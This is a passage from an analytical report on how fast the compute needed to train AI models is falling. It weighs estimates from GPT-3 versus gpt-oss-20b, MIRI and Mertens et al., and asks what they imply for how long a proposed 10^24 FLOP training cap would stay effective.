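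Known improvements could produce a saving in the lower part of that range without the Transformer. GPT-3 used 1.6 to 3 times the compute it needed because its size and training data were poorly balanced. Patel and Han found a 15-fold gain from newer public recipes and datasets together, and mixture-of-experts may add another 2- to 7-fold gain. Multiplied together, these give a saving of 48- to 315-fold, or 2.2- to 3.2-fold a year over five years. This estimate is rough because the gains probably overlap and two of them come from much smaller models.

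The comparison also doesn't account for reasoning training, which gpt-oss-20b had and GPT-3 did not. A reasoning model can use more compute to answer each question, so part of gpt-oss-20b's higher score may come from compute outside the training budget. The comparison is still useful because both models are real and the budget, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, is much larger than in the LSTM experiments.

### Whether a cap on training runs would last

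How fast training gets cheaper matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends a maximum of 10^24 FLOP. Such a cap weakens over time, because better methods let developers train more capable models within it. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. It therefore also calls for limits on algorithmic research, which it acknowledges would be controversial.

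Forethought argues that the threefold rate is a weak premise. If much of the historical saving came from growing budgets, methods should improve more slowly once a cap stops that growth. The cap would then last longer than the proposal assumes, and restrictions on research would be less necessary.

The choice of rate makes a large difference. Forethought gives 10^26 FLOP as the current size of training runs in another proposal, *AI 2040*. The table shows how long it would take for a model that needs 10^26 FLOP to fit under a cap of 10^24, a 100-fold reduction:

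| Saving per year | Basis for the rate | Years until the model fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.17 times | Later refinements and mixture-of-experts, 2017–2023 | 29 |
| 1.58 times | Gain at 10^18 FLOP, 2012–2023 | 10 |
| 3 times | The proposal's assumption | 4.2 |
| 16 times | MIRI's lower catch-up estimate | 1.7 |
| 60 times | MIRI's higher catch-up estimate | 1.1 |

Forethought is right that the historical trend is poor evidence for a threefold saving at constant compute. But the first two rates are also poor guides to how long a cap would last, because they cover only improvements in loss up to 2023 and leave out better data, distillation and reasoning training. Most of the second rate also comes from the Transformer, which developers under a cap would already have. The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b avoids these problems and gives a range that includes the proposal's threefold rate.

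Developers under a cap could also keep using methods that already work below it. At 10^24 FLOP, for example, a well-designed mixture-of-experts model may need less than a tenth of the compute of a dense one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* finds that some improvements, such as layer normalization, help even with very little compute, and suggests that AI could keep progressing under hardware controls if researchers discovered more such improvements.

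*AI 2040* instead proposes letting training runs grow to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts this would work, because larger runs would make scale-dependent improvements more valuable and easier to notice. This objection depends less on the exact historical rate, but it assumes that many such improvements remain undiscovered.

### Catching up between 2023 and 2025

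MIRI measures this kind of catching up more directly and estimates a saving of 16- to 60-fold a year. The models it compares all date from long after the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so that switch cannot explain the result. The lower figure is the median saving across a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. The higher figure is rounded up from 57, an average that the analyst weighted by judgement.

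The individual estimates range from about a 2-fold saving a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another. Some of this variation reflects differences between companies. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less estimated compute. A line through those two models shows an enormous yearly saving, although nobody could have made that much progress in a week.

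However, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B do not account for the whole estimate. When the analyst removed both models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection that the estimate depended entirely on them. The two also made similar forecasts of the compute needed to reach a score of about 65, which DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The analyst expected it to fall 20-fold over the following year, and the critic about 13-fold.

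A comparison of two Alibaba models also suggests that the compute needed for training is falling fast. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute, and outperformed it when allowed to reason. That is equivalent to a 40-fold saving a year. But the newer model writes much longer answers and costs more to run, so some of the cost has moved from training to use. Before reasoning training, the base models were about equally capable.

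The estimate may overstate how much training methods have improved, because developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks and the compute figures generally exclude post-training. MIRI's analyst gives an overall best guess of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold, which extends below the proposal's threefold rate.

Developers with less compute also often rely on larger existing models to catch up. They can distil a small model from a large one, or use the large one to write training text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that these methods are the main reason the compute needed to run a model of a given quality has been falling about threefold a year. Under a long-lasting cap on training compute, there would be no new large models to learn from, so these developers might catch up more slowly. But they could still learn from existing 10^26-FLOP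 models to reach today's capabilities, unless the owners restricted access.

There is little reason to expect a cap to delay access to existing capabilities for longer than a threefold yearly saving implies. A cap could do more to slow the development of models better than today's best.

### Whether the advantage belongs to particular developers

A small developer benefits from a better method only if it can learn or copy that method. To see how much progress is shared among developers, Mertens and colleagues divided the differences among their 809 models into four parts: training compute, progress common to all developers, differences between companies, and differences between individual models.

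For the highest-scoring models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance on MMLU-Pro. The best score rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while estimated training compute grew about 5,000-fold. According to the fitted formula, that growth alone would have raised the score even more, but GPT-4.5 was less efficient than OpenAI's other models, which offset some of the benefit.

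OpenAI does not publish GPT-4.5's training compute, so the 5,000-fold figure is uncertain. The researchers repeated the analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from one outside source, and compute was still the main cause of improvement among the best models. But they excluded reasoning models, so their result may not apply to the newest systems.

The differences between companies are large, but they don't show that the companies with the best models also have the most efficient methods. Compared with small developers, Microsoft got about 61 times as much performance out of its compute, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. The estimate for OpenAI is about 10 times, but it is too uncertain to rule out no advantage. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the most efficient developers may be those that focus on small models, though the evidence for this is weak. Small models take less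 compute to experiment on, so developers can refine them more.

Efficiency matters much more for models below the top of the ranking. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guesses, fell 50-fold, from 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 2.5 × 10^21 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally to this reduction. With small developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

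These figures show how little compute a developer needs to produce a small model, but some don't cover producing one from scratch. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B by shrinking a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result to imitate the original. The 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP is far too little to include the compute used to train the larger model.
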